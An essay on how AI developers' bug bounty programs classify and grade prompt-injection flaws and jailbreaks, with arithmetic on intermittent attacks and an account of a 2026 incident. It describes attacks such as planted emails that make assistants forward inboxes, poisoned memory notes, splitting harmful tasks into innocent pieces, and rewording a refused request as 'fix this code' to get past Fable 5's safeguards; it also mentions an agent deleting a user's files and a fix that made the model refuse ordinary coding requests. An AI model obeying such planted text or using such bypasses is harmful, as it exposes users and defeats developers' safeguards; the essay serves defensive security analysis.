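Google's most serious category, S1, covers rogue actions, which must have "a clear security impact". *IA : un bug bounty de Google avec jusqu'à 30 000 $*, an article on the French technology site Génération-NT, gives the example of planted text that makes a Google Home device unlock a door. For data exfiltration, its example is an assistant that summarizes its user's email and sends the summary to an attacker.

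Context manipulation is less familiar because ordinary software has no close equivalent. Many assistants keep notes about their users between conversations. An attacker who adds a false note could influence the assistant's advice for weeks after the user has closed the document that contained the planted text. The damage from any one conversation may be small, and the user may have no reason to connect it to the attack.

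Press coverage of Google's program seems inconsistent about prompt injection. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine list it among the exclusions, but TechRadar lists it among the qualifying vulnerabilities, and a prompt injection opens the door in Génération-NT's example. Google probably pays when planted text makes a model do something harmful to someone, and not when it merely changes the model's reply. A tester who reports "prompt injection in Gemini" still has to show that it opens a door, leaks a mailbox or does something else in the table.

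Phishing is harder to classify. Suppose an attacker's email makes an assistant tell its user that their bank has frozen their account and that they should call a certain number. The user could lose a lot of money. But Google's phishing category, as SecurityWeek describes it, requires persistent web code that reaches other users, and a false warning in a summary is neither web code nor a change to the user's account. Google would probably treat it as a content problem, which seems wrong, since people are likely to trust a warning from their own assistant more than one from a stranger.

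Google also sorts its products into three tiers. The flagship tier covers AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps, and core Workspace applications such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The standard tier covers AI Studio (where developers try out Google's models), the coding agent Jules, and less central Workspace applications. The third tier covers AI features in other Google products, with some exceptions. The tiers affect payment more than validity, so an attack that qualifies in Gmail would generally qualify in Jules for less money. The tiers are a sensible but crude proxy for harm. Flagship products tend to have more users and hold more of their private data, but a hijacked coding agent with access to a company's source code could do more damage than a hijacked calendar.

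### OpenAI's categories

OpenAI organizes its list more by which part of its business is at risk than by type of damage. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the first group covers agents, including the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex, Operator (which uses websites on a person's behalf) and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services.

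OpenAI pays if an attacker's text can hijack a victim's agent at least 50% of the time and make it take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. It also counts flaws in connections built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of plugging agents into outside apps and data. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, describes these as flaws that let someone trick, misconfigure or bypass a connection and cause real harm, such as acting under another person's account.

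OpenAI also pays for reports of one of its agents performing a disallowed action on OpenAI's own website at scale. The attacker would usually be the agent's user, and OpenAI would be the victim. Scale matters because OpenAI can undo a single unwanted action, but thousands could overwhelm a service or distort its records. The program also covers any other potentially harmful action by an agent if the harm is plausible and material.

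The second group is proprietary information, and OpenAI specifically mentions outputs that return this kind of information about a model's reasoning. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI doesn't normally show users the raw text. A competitor could use that text to learn how the model solves problems or to train another model.

OpenAI's public bug bounty program accepts reports of tricking a model into revealing its reasoning, but not reports of jailbreaks. In both cases the tester works in their own account and harms no other user, so whether a flaw stays within the tester's session can't explain the different treatment. The program treats them differently because it counts the loss of OpenAI's own trade secrets but not the harm a jailbreak causes to strangers.

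The third group, account and platform integrity, covers ways to bypass OpenAI's anti-automation checks, manipulate the signals that make an account look trustworthy, and evade a suspension or ban. Quinn mentions flaws that allow mass account creation. None of this needs an AI model, and a social network could run the same program. OpenAI probably includes it because someone who misuses a model on a large scale needs accounts to do it. If a flaw gives a user features or data beyond their permissions, OpenAI wants it reported to its security bounty instead.

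### Microsoft's severity scale

Microsoft added AI flaws to the severity scale it already used for software. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) explains that getting text into a prompt isn't a vulnerability by itself. The text has to change the model's behavior substantially, for example by setting it to a completely different task, so an irrelevant sentence doesn't count. If only the attacker sees the manipulated response, the flaw is out of scope.

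In its published severity table, Microsoft then considers how much help the attacker needs from the victim. A prompt injection that steals another user's data or performs privileged actions in their name is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and Important if they have to click at least once. If the injection only influences what the model writes, Microsoft treats it as a content issue and assesses it separately. The email at the start of this section would be Critical if the assistant acted on its own, and Important if it first asked, "Shall I forward these messages?" and the user clicked yes.

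That question about clicks also matters to Google, because it pays for leaks that happen without the user's approval. Many developers make their agents ask before doing anything risky, but it isn't clear how much this protects users. A user who has approved forty harmless requests that day may approve the forty-first without reading it. Microsoft's scale handles this better than a yes-or-no rule, since a flaw that needs a careless click still counts but ranks lower.

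Microsoft also grades leaks of training data. It rates a flaw Moderate if an attacker can work out whether a particular confidential record was in the training data, and Important if the attacker can reconstruct the record. In either case the attacker must reach a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy, so Microsoft already accepts that some AI findings are a matter of probability.

Microsoft rates model theft as Critical when an attacker uses only a confidential model's responses to build a functionally equivalent copy. Google's model theft criteria before October 2025 covered only attacks that extracted the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. Microsoft's rule seems better to me, since a thief whose copy works just as well has little reason to care whether its weights match the original's.

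### Sorting some examples

The table applies these rules to five invented cases. Company staff who see a real report might reasonably decide differently, particularly on the last three.

| Case | Google | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted email makes an assistant forward the inbox | Valid | Valid if it works at least half the time | Critical, or Important if the victim must click |
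| A user makes a chatbot swear | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Planted text makes an assistant give its user false information | Probably invalid | Valid only if the harm is material | Content issue |
| A user extracts the developer's hidden instructions to the model | Valid under the earlier rules if they contained sensitive information | Valid if they expose proprietary information | Not in scope |
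| A coding agent deletes its user's files by mistake | Probably invalid | Possibly valid | No matching category |

The swearing chatbot fails almost every part of the test, for the reasons given in the previous section. Génération-NT also reports that Google thinks content problems need long-term work across several disciplines, which doesn't suit a one-off reward.

The coding agent is the hardest case because it causes real harm without an attacker. Google's categories all describe attacks, and Google directs reports of misaligned behavior to in-product feedback. OpenAI's announcement lists other harmful actions without mentioning an attacker, but the program rules that ITPro describes require that an attacker be able to abuse the flaw. A tester whose agent deleted their files could therefore appear eligible for payment under the announcement but not under the rules.

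If an agent deletes files during ordinary work, the safest course for the tester would be to show how someone could cause the deletion on purpose, for example by planting a misleading file in a shared project. This makes the report easier to rate, but it also encourages testers to look for accidents they can present as attacks. Accidental deletions probably put more people at risk than a rare attack does, so a public bounty should have a clear way to accept reports of them.

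### When the flaw works only some of the time

Every condition so far assumes that the developer can see the flaw happen. Sending the same request to the same version of an ordinary program usually produces the same result. But a language model normally chooses each piece of its output partly at random, so the same planted email might take over an assistant on one attempt and do nothing on the next.

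Google had trouble reproducing reported problems during its first year of paying for AI flaws. Results can differ between models and over time, as the previous section mentioned, and they can also change with the developer's instructions to the model. Attacks over several turns are harder to repeat because each reply changes what comes next. A problem that disappears when Google adjusts a model can also return after a later adjustment. Google said it would explore ways to collect the technical details needed to reproduce a flaw without compromising users' privacy.

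Those details wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the result can vary even with the same request, model and settings. Google's staff said they couldn't tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was in error, or the flaw "just happens about once every hundred times" and they needed to keep trying.

It's easy to work out how long they would have to keep trying. If a flaw fires with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing nothing in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a flaw that fires once in 100 tries:

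- After 20 tries, the chance of having seen nothing is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.
- After 100 tries, it is still about 37%.
- It drops below 5% only at the 299th try.

If a flaw appears in about 1% of attempts, an engineer who gives up after 20 attempts will wrongly reject about four out of five genuine reports of it. The number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing a flaw at least once is roughly three divided by its rate. A flaw that appears 10% of the time needs 29 attempts, and one that appears half the time needs 5.

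This makes OpenAI's 50% rule attractive to triagers. If a hijack works half the time, five attempts will show it at least once in about 97% of cases. A reliable example also helps whoever repairs the flaw. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI now pays extra for high-quality reports in its security bounty. OpenAI's reason is that a reliable proof of concept isolates the bug, shows when someone can exploit it and demonstrates the impact.

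Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that, for its Android and Chrome programs, Google also now prefers short reports containing a reproducer (the input that triggers the flaw) and whatever else it needs to validate the bug. AI has made long, detailed write-ups easy to produce, so a convincing description is weaker evidence of a real bug than it used to be. For a flaw in an AI model, though, a reproducer that works only once in 100 tries looks much like a false report.

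### Checking a 50% rule

OpenAI's announcement sets the rate at 50% but doesn't say how many tries to use, and the number of tries makes a large difference. Suppose an engineer tries a hijack ten times and accepts it if it works at least five times. The middle column below shows how often a hijack would be accepted, depending on how often it really works. The last column shows the same for 100 tries and at least 50 successes.

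| True success rate | Passes with 10 tries | Passes with 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

With ten tries, about one in seven flaws with a true rate of 30% will pass, and more than a third of those exactly at the 50% threshold will fail. A hundred tries separate a 30% flaw from a 70% flaw almost perfectly. A flaw at exactly 50% still has close to an even chance of failing, and more tries won't help much because its true rate is the same as the threshold.

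Testers can also choose which results to report. If an attack works 30% of the time, a tester who runs five batches of ten attempts has about a 56% chance that at least one batch will have five or more successes. The tester could then submit a genuine video of only that batch. So a developer has to rerun the attack or ask for the log of every attempt, including the failures.

ITPro reports that OpenAI's program more generally requires issues to be "consistently reproducible", and Piao and colleagues found that Meta excludes problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Without a number, one engineer could take "consistently" to mean nine times in ten and another to mean more than once. A tester can at least check a result against OpenAI's 50% figure before sending the report.

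### Whether attackers need a 50% success rate

A 50% floor measures how easy a flaw is to confirm, not how dangerous it is. Sending email costs almost nothing, so an attacker could send a planted email to 10,000 people who use the same assistant. If it works 1% of the time, the attacker can expect to take over about 100 inboxes, yet OpenAI's rule would exclude the flaw.

An attacker with only one target can also try repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, 69 attempts with a 1% chance of success each are about as likely to succeed at least once as a single attempt with a 50% chance. The attacker could place the same text in many documents, or in a web page that an agent visits every day.

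This may overstate the danger for several reasons. A spam filter might catch the repeated messages, or the victim might notice them. A failed attempt may alert someone if the assistant mentions that it found a suspicious instruction. The attempts may not be independent, since whatever made the first one fail for a particular user could make all of them fail. And some attackers get only one chance, such as when an agent visits a page once to buy something. A high floor makes more sense for those attacks.

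Security programs already deal with software flaws that attackers can exploit only occasionally. Some require two operations to happen in a particular order, which may take thousands of automated attempts. CVSS gives a lower score to an attack that is difficult to carry out, but doesn't exclude it. Google's abuse program also rates probability separately from impact. It considers what the attacker needs beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and how likely the victim is to notice. The program can still reward a flaw with high impact and low probability.

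A developer could do something similar with agents by asking testers for the chance that an attack succeeds at least once in a realistic number of attempts. An email attack that works 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once over 100 messages, and a developer that thought 100 messages realistic would accept it as a finding. An attack on a purchase page that the agent sees once would have to work on the first attempt. The developer would have to decide what's realistic for each product, and testers would argue with the answer, as they already do about severity. The harm should matter as well, because a hijack that empties a bank account one time in twenty is worse than one that renames a calendar event nine times in ten.

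To accept rarer flaws, the developer would still have to run each reported attack hundreds of times before accepting the report, then hundreds more to check that a fix had worked. If a flaw occurred once in 100 tries before the fix, 20 clean runs afterward would be almost no evidence that the fix worked. It would take 299 clean runs to be reasonably sure that the rate had dropped below 1%. This would be impractical by hand, but a developer could automate most of it for its own agents with test accounts and a script that checks whether the forbidden action happened. It would then have much less reason to reject an attack just because it fails more often than it works.

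## When a universal jailbreak counts as a finding

A bounty that paid for merely showing that a frontier model can be jailbroken would give the developer no new information, because this is almost certainly true of any frontier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the company's flagship model that September, acknowledges that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. The company aims to make them slow and laborious to find.

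To decide whether a jailbreak is universal, developers write a fixed list of forbidden questions before testing starts. A tester passes by finding one technique that gets the model to answer every question on the list. Two engineers can check a submission against the list and agree on the result.

A bounty program's test questions stand in for everything an attacker might ask. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) argues that for a model to make a person without scientific training dangerous, its answers would have to be reliable, since a novice can't spot the wrong ones. They would also have to go well beyond general knowledge and cover the vast majority of the points where the person got stuck. The paper therefore defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets highly detailed harmful information on the vast majority of queries in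 a specific domain. A technique that works on every question about biology but none about hacking would qualify.

In their test, Sharma and colleagues gave testers ten questions whose answers would not be dangerous to spread. This let testers prove that a safeguard had failed without anyone handling dangerous instructions, but the less the questions resemble what an attacker would ask, the less useful the test is. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered.

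### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has changed its rules in every round.

| Start | System | Questions | Conditions | Separate prize for using several prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten, on biology and chemistry | One prompt, clean chat | Yes |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten, on biology and chemistry | One prompt, clean chat, no moderation triggered | Yes |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Five, on biology | One prompt, clean chat, no moderation triggered | No |
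| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | A "predefined biosafety challenge" of unstated length | A universal jailbreak | None listed |

A clean chat is a new conversation. On the plainest reading, the tester can't spend twenty messages leading the model toward the subject, which is one of the methods people used against Anthropic's classifiers. The condition makes a report easy to check, since an engineer only has to paste the prompt into a new conversation. But a real attacker has no reason to start afresh, so a slow attack could fail OpenAI's test even if it works every time and is at least as dangerous as a one-message attack that passes. OpenAI tests its models internally against attackers who adapt over several turns, so it presumably doesn't consider slow attacks harmless.

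OpenAI added the moderation condition for GPT-5. It didn't define moderation, but it probably meant the automated monitors that run alongside the model. In the version OpenAI describes for Astra, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on biology or hacking. If it does, a slower model classifies the threat the reply poses and blocks the worst replies. Under the published rules, a prompt that got all ten answers while setting off an alarm could have won in July 2025 but not in September. The change makes sense because OpenAI can ban an account that keeps setting off alarms before its owner has learned much. Testers can see when a reply is blocked but may not see when their account is flagged, so whether a run counts may depend on records that only OpenAI has.

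OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which sets the rules for the April round, cut the number of questions from ten to five, dropped chemistry, and limited testing to the desktop version of the company's coding agent. OpenAI did not publicly explain these decisions. One guess is that its protections had improved so much that answering ten questions would have looked hopeless to the people it wanted to attract.

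The July 2026 notice, which made the program ongoing and private, contains less detail. OpenAI kept the GPT-5.5 challenge open until 27 July, after which only GPT-5.6 was in scope. As in earlier rounds, it offers smaller awards for "partial wins" at its discretion, but it does not define a partial win.

OpenAI has not publicly moved the scope to GPT-6. It released Astra on 3 September 2026 and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, but in October its notice still named only GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it would tell participants about later changes, so they may know of a newer scope that is not public.

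The difference matters because a jailbreak of the old model may not work on the new one. OpenAI ran the same adversarial prompts about high-risk biology against several models, with the production monitors switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the generation named in the bounty, refused 5.8% of them, and Astra refused 97.3%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI's automated attackers wrote the prompts to beat earlier GPT models, but a prompt that wins a bounty against GPT-5.6 could still easily fail against Astra. It is more likely to matter for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which OpenAI released with the same safeguards it used for GPT-5.6.

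### Anthropic's definition and its rubric

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which sets the rules for its continuing program on HackerOne, requires a jailbreak to be universal, detailed and about biological threats. Anthropic describes a universal jailbreak as "a generalized technique that reliably elicits policy-violating responses" whatever the request, whereas a narrow one depends on the particular question or context. Accepted participants receive a set of harmful biological questions, and the technique has to extract answers to them.

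In both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs, which used to cover more subjects, "universal" now means universal within biology. In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) asked for jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, then narrowed this to biological threats later that month. OpenAI made a similar change when it dropped chemistry.

Anthropic asks for a technique, while OpenAI asks for a prompt. A technique can be a procedure that rewrites each question, so the wording differs every time. Sharma and colleagues explicitly allow automated techniques like this. A strict reader of OpenAI's rules might reject one because it isn't a single prompt, even though an attacker could automate the rewriting and use it just as easily.

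Anthropic also gives testers access to a copy of whatever model and classifiers currently protect its most advanced system, rather than tying the program to a named model. The scope therefore updates without a new announcement.

Anthropic grades answers on a sliding scale for detail and accuracy, but keeps the rubric private. The best public account of such a rubric is Sharma and colleagues' description of Anthropic's 2024 program. They collected several answers to each question from a helpful-only model, meaning one trained without refusals. A language model then listed the specific facts that most of those answers shared. It left out words already in the question and safety warnings that weren't essential to the answer, so that a polite refusal wouldn't score. Another model counted how many items on the list appeared in a tester's answer. The answer passed if it scored at least half the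 average score of the helpful-only model's answers.

Suppose a checklist has 12 items, the helpful-only model averages 10, and the pass mark is 5. An answer with 6 items passes with 60% of the helpful-only model's average. An answer with 4 items fails, even if they are the facts a novice would find hardest to look up, because each item is worth one point.

Sharma and colleagues found that the best-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading rather than defeating the classifiers. Some testers reworded harmful questions until they were nearly innocent, then earned points for the textbook chemistry or biology in the answers. Others got the model to write such long answers that some of the text was bound to match the checklist. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were far less useful than their scores suggested.

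Automated graders can also fail an answer for the wrong reason. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an account of Anthropic's week-long public challenge that February, reports that the grader, Anthropic's model Claude, refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results. That share is small, but a tester who has answered every other question would want a person to check a failed answer to the last one.

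### Universal, borderline, many-prompt and narrow

The February 2025 challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons. Four entrants got detailed answers to all eight, but Anthropic judged that only one had used a universal jailbreak. It called a second entrant's jailbreak borderline. That entrant had fed the model parts of the answer to get past the last question, and had needed to change the technique substantially for some of the others. The remaining two did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

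If the attacker has to supply parts of the answer, that is a good reason to downgrade a jailbreak, since a novice who already knew those parts would need the model less. If the jailbreak has to be changed substantially for each new question, that is a weaker reason, though the attacker does need some skill to make the changes. The four kinds of jailbreak differ mainly in how much work the attacker must do for each new question.

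| Kind | Work needed for the next question | OpenAI's treatment | Anthropic's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | None, or a mechanical change | Full award | Eligible for the top award |
| Borderline | Some redesign, or partial knowledge of the answer | At its discretion | Recognized separately in the 2025 challenge |
| Many-prompt | A new jailbreak | Smaller prize in 2025, discretionary since | Smaller prize in the 2025 challenge |
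| Narrow | The old jailbreak is no help | Discretionary at most | Outside the main aim of the program |

A many-prompt jailbreak can give an attacker the same answers to the ten test questions as a universal one. The difference matters because those questions are only a sample, and somebody following a long procedure will have more. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker only has to type each new question, rather than find another prompt that works for it.

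### The arithmetic of a question set

Suppose a prompt gets a usable answer to each question 80% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting usable answers to all n questions in one run is 0.8ⁿ, which is 10.7% for ten questions and 32.8% for five. By cutting the list from ten questions to five, OpenAI would have roughly tripled the same prompt's chance of passing. To pass half the time, a prompt would need a success rate per question of 93% with ten questions and 87% with five.

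Treating the attempts as independent is unrealistic, because questions about the same subject go through the same classifier, and a technique that fools it on one probably fools it on others. In the extreme case, a prompt with an 80% average success rate works on either every question or none, so it would clear all ten 80% of the time. Unequal difficulty lowers the chance of clearing all ten. If the prompt works 88% of the time on nine questions and 8% of the time on the tenth, the average is still 80%, but with independent attempts the chance of clearing all ten is only 2.5%.

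The questions in real sets vary widely in difficulty. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 30 reports passed the half-detail mark on the easiest of their ten questions but only four did on the hardest, so at most four could have passed on all ten. When a test requires every answer, including one very hard question can matter more than how many questions there are.

Retries matter even more. Here is the same 80% prompt if the tester can try each question again and keep the best answer:

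| Attempts at each question | Clears ten questions | Clears five questions |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10.7% | 32.8% |
| Two | 66.5% | 81.5% |
| Three | 92.3% | 96.1% |

With one retry per question, a ten-question test is easier than a five-question test with no retries. A prompt that works only half the time would clear all ten questions about once in 1,000 runs with one attempt at each, but 73% of the time with five. The number of attempts allowed therefore matters more than the number of questions, but OpenAI's published rules don't mention it.

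For most of its 2024 program, Anthropic told testers which answers had passed and then allowed one resubmission. Sharma and colleagues note that a real attacker wouldn't get this feedback and usually couldn't judge the answers alone. Real attackers can keep retrying, though, and OpenAI's moderation condition partly reflects the risk of doing so, because a failed attempt that sets off a monitor counts against the tester. In its own tests of Astra, OpenAI allows an attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them. The bounty sets nearly the opposite standard, since it requires the attacker to succeed every time.

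A perfect score is also limited evidence of breadth. If the questions were a random sample of what an attacker might ask, a technique that worked on only 74% of such questions would still pass a ten-question test about 5% of the time. On a five-question test, a technique that worked on only 55% would pass equally often. Passing five questions is therefore decent evidence that a technique works on more than half of the subject, but weak evidence that it works on nearly all of it. Testers who can see the questions will also tune their technique to them. A developer could address both problems by testing the winning prompt on another twenty questions that it keeps secret.

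### Nine answers out of ten, and other hard cases

A prompt that answers nine of ten questions fails OpenAI's test, though OpenAI may pay a discretionary amount for a partial win. It would surely meet Sharma and colleagues' definition, which requires answers to only "the vast majority" of questions. Their 2024 program scaled payments with the number of questions answered, which seems fairer because the one failure could be bad luck. But if the prompt fails on the same question every time, the developer should examine that question. It may cover the one step that an attacker can't do without, in which case the safeguard is still protecting the most important information.

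Vague answers should fail, and a checklist catches most of them. Wrong answers are harder to catch, because an answer can mention all the right items but get the quantities or the order wrong, and a grader that looks for items may pass it. For a later set of automated tests, Sharma and colleagues added checks that the answer addressed the original question and covered at least two distinct harmful topics. Neither check would reliably catch a wrong number.

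A reduced award seems about right for a jailbreak that produces a confident wrong answer, and Anthropic's sliding scale allows for one. A novice who followed the answer would fail, so it isn't obvious that the developer should pay for it. But the safeguard still let the model answer. Only the error prevented harm, and a later model may answer correctly.

The most awkward case is an attack that breaks a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, which was one of the methods testers tried on Anthropic's classifiers. If the model was meant to answer every piece, the tester hasn't bypassed anything, so by the usual definition there's no jailbreak, even if the pieces add up to a forbidden answer. A grader that scores each piece separately would probably find none either. OpenAI notes in its threat model for cyberattacks that a user can combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products.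 But its biology bounty asks for one prompt in a clean chat, so an attack spread over several chats would fall outside it. Blocking a single prompt wouldn't fix such an attack. The developer would have to recognize a pattern across conversations, and it could learn more about that by commissioning a study than by waiting for bounty reports.

Under the GPT-5.5 rules, a universal jailbreak qualifies only if it works in Codex Desktop, whether or not it works on other products. Testing on a single product makes results reproducible, but attackers will go wherever protection is weakest, and protection varies. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring for misaligned agents doesn't cover every way of connecting to Astra. A sensible rule would use one product for the main test and also accept a universal jailbreak on any other publicly available product.

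One report in Sharma and colleagues' program seemed to show a universal jailbreak, but a mistake in the surrounding software had let testers keep reading up to 128 tokens (roughly a paragraph) after the classifier flagged the output. The researchers didn't count this as a classifier failure, which is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but an attacker would still have got the text. A bounty on a live product should treat such a report as a finding and let the engineers work out which component failed.

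### Does breadth miss the dangerous jailbreaks?

Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had set its testers the goal of a single universal jailbreak. He thought a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps. He's right about the headline results, which can leave out partial successes. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that no attack on a newer system got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an undefended model's, which would be true even if one had succeeded on seven. His criticism is weaker when applied to the payments, since Anthropic's 2024 program did pay for partial success.

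The best argument for breadth is that building a weapon takes many steps, and an attacker must get all of them right. In a simple model from Sharma and colleagues, each step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Judging by their most successful tester, an attacker facing the classifiers gets a fully detailed answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise. The chance of completing each step is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%, or 77%. Over 50 steps, the attacker's chance of success falls from about 8% with an unguarded model to about 2 in a million with the classifiers, a reduction of roughly 36,000-fold. In Sharma and colleagues' own simulation, the reduction was about 100,000-fold.

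These numbers depend heavily on the number of steps and on the steps being independent, and Sharma and colleagues admit that real attackers could recover from some mistakes by asking again. If an attacker is stuck on only three steps, the chance of success falls from 86% to 46% under the same assumptions. This reduction is useful, but it hardly justifies ignoring a jailbreak that answers one of the three questions perfectly.

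The case for requiring a universal jailbreak depends on who the attacker is. OpenAI says it is less concerned about a single reply getting past one layer of defense, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over several steps. That fits a novice trying to make a known pathogen, which is the main biological danger OpenAI currently plans for. It fits much less well for an expert who needs help with only one problem. OpenAI says it has begun preparing for models that could help experts create new pathogens. Once a model can do that, a bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks will not reward researchers for finding the narrower ones that could be enough for an expert.

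Breadth also matters, regardless of the number of steps, because other people can reuse a broad jailbreak. If someone posts one online, a thousand unskilled people can each use it to ask their own question. A narrow jailbreak helps only those who want the same answer. Breadth is therefore a good guide to which reported jailbreaks a developer should fix first, even if it's an imperfect guide to danger.

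OpenAI already combines the two ideas for cyberattacks. It gives priority to attacks that people can reuse widely, but also tracks narrower failures that enable "a consequential step" toward severe harm. A biology bounty could do the same by treating a few of its questions as serious enough that a reliable, detailed answer to any one of them counts as a finding. Telling testers which questions these are would reveal which steps matter most, and that would help an attacker. The developer could keep that part of the scoring private, as Anthropic does with its rubric, and still tell testers that a narrow jailbreak may earn a full award.

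## Grading how serious a jailbreak is

A developer that accepts narrow jailbreaks as well as universal ones has to decide which matter most, since it can't fix them all at once and shouldn't pay the same for each. Software companies do this with CVSS, which scores severity from 0 to 10. GitLab's staff, for example, use it to score valid reports. AI developers had no agreed equivalent in June 2026, when a leading model went offline for nearly three weeks because of a dispute over how serious one jailbreak was.

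### How CVSS arrives at a number

CVSS assigns each answer a fixed value and calculates the score from those values. The table shows this calculation for the example from GitLab's handbook that scores 4.8, using the values in version 3.1. The last column gives the answers for a typical jailbreak.

| Question | GitLab's example | Value | A typical jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker work from? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 | Anywhere on the network |
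| Is the attack hard to carry out? | Yes | 0.44 | Varies |
| Does the attacker need an account? | No | 0.85 | An ordinary one |
| Does a victim have to do something? | No | 0.85 | No victim is present |
| How much confidentiality is lost? | A little | 0.22 | None |
| How much integrity is lost? | None | 0 | None |
| How much availability is lost? | A little | 0.22 | None |

CVSS multiplies the first four values together and then by 8.22, which gives 2.22 for how exploitable the flaw is. For the damage, it subtracts each loss from 1, multiplies the results (0.78 × 1 × 0.78), subtracts the product from 1, and multiplies by 6.42, which gives 2.51. The two parts add up to a little over 4.7, which CVSS rounds up to 4.8. If the attack were easy to carry out, the score would be 6.5.

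A jailbreak scores zero because its last three answers are all "none", and CVSS ignores how easy an attack is if it does no damage. Version 4 also counts losses in systems beyond the one with the flaw, such as a loss of confidentiality for information a second system manages, which CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* defines. Those losses are closer to the harm a jailbreak could do, because somebody might use the model's help to break into a hospital's computers. But when an engineer grades the jailbreak, nobody knows which system will be attacked, if any.

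CVSS scores also don't account for what the attacker could have done without the flaw. A broken password reset is just as bad for its victims if another company's website has one too, but a jailbreak that produces information anyone can find with a search engine does almost no harm.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive security work.

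Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The best public description of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic had privately sent her the report for her opinion. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, her post for her company, Luta Security, explains that the researchers asked several Claude models to check code for security problems. Some of it was open-source code with publicly known flaws, and some was new code with flaws planted in it. Fable 5 declined, so the researchers asked the models to "fix this code" instead. That worked, and they turned the output by hand, in several steps, into scripts that test the patches.

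Anthropic agrees that the method got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities, but adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS says this was the first time the government had used these powers to restrict an AI model.

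Moussouris called for the controls to be lifted, and more than a hundred security experts did the same, as Techzine reported. Most of them can't have seen the report, since she appears to have been the only outside expert who had. On 26 June the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards, and The Record reports that it endorsed the result. Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine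 coding and debugging.

### An argument about severity

Moussouris argued that the researchers hadn't bypassed anything. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she called this the most valuable thing an AI model can do for them. The prompts worked because they were defensive requests, so removing the model's ability to answer them would make it worse at repairing software. She expected many other models, including foreign ones that US export controls can't reach, to match these abilities within months. Even if "fix this code" counted as a jailbreak, it was too weak to justify the government's response. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the technique easy, but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk from attackers using it.

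Anthropic chose her, so she may seem partial to the company, but she told a journalist that it wasn't paying her, according to a passage Willison quoted on his blog. She also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, whose decision she was criticizing.

She was partly wrong in predicting that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defense. Anthropic did block the technique, but the fix made the model refuse more requests from ordinary programmers, so her second prediction was more accurate than her first.

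The government has made few of its reasons public. According to CNAS, officials believed that the jailbreak let people extract information useful for cyberattacks, and the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix it and disable access. Officials may also have worried about what else the method could unlock. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If Fable 5 is the same model behind a set of safeguards, and rewording a request gets past them, it's reasonable to ask how much of Mythos 5's ability is now available to anyone.

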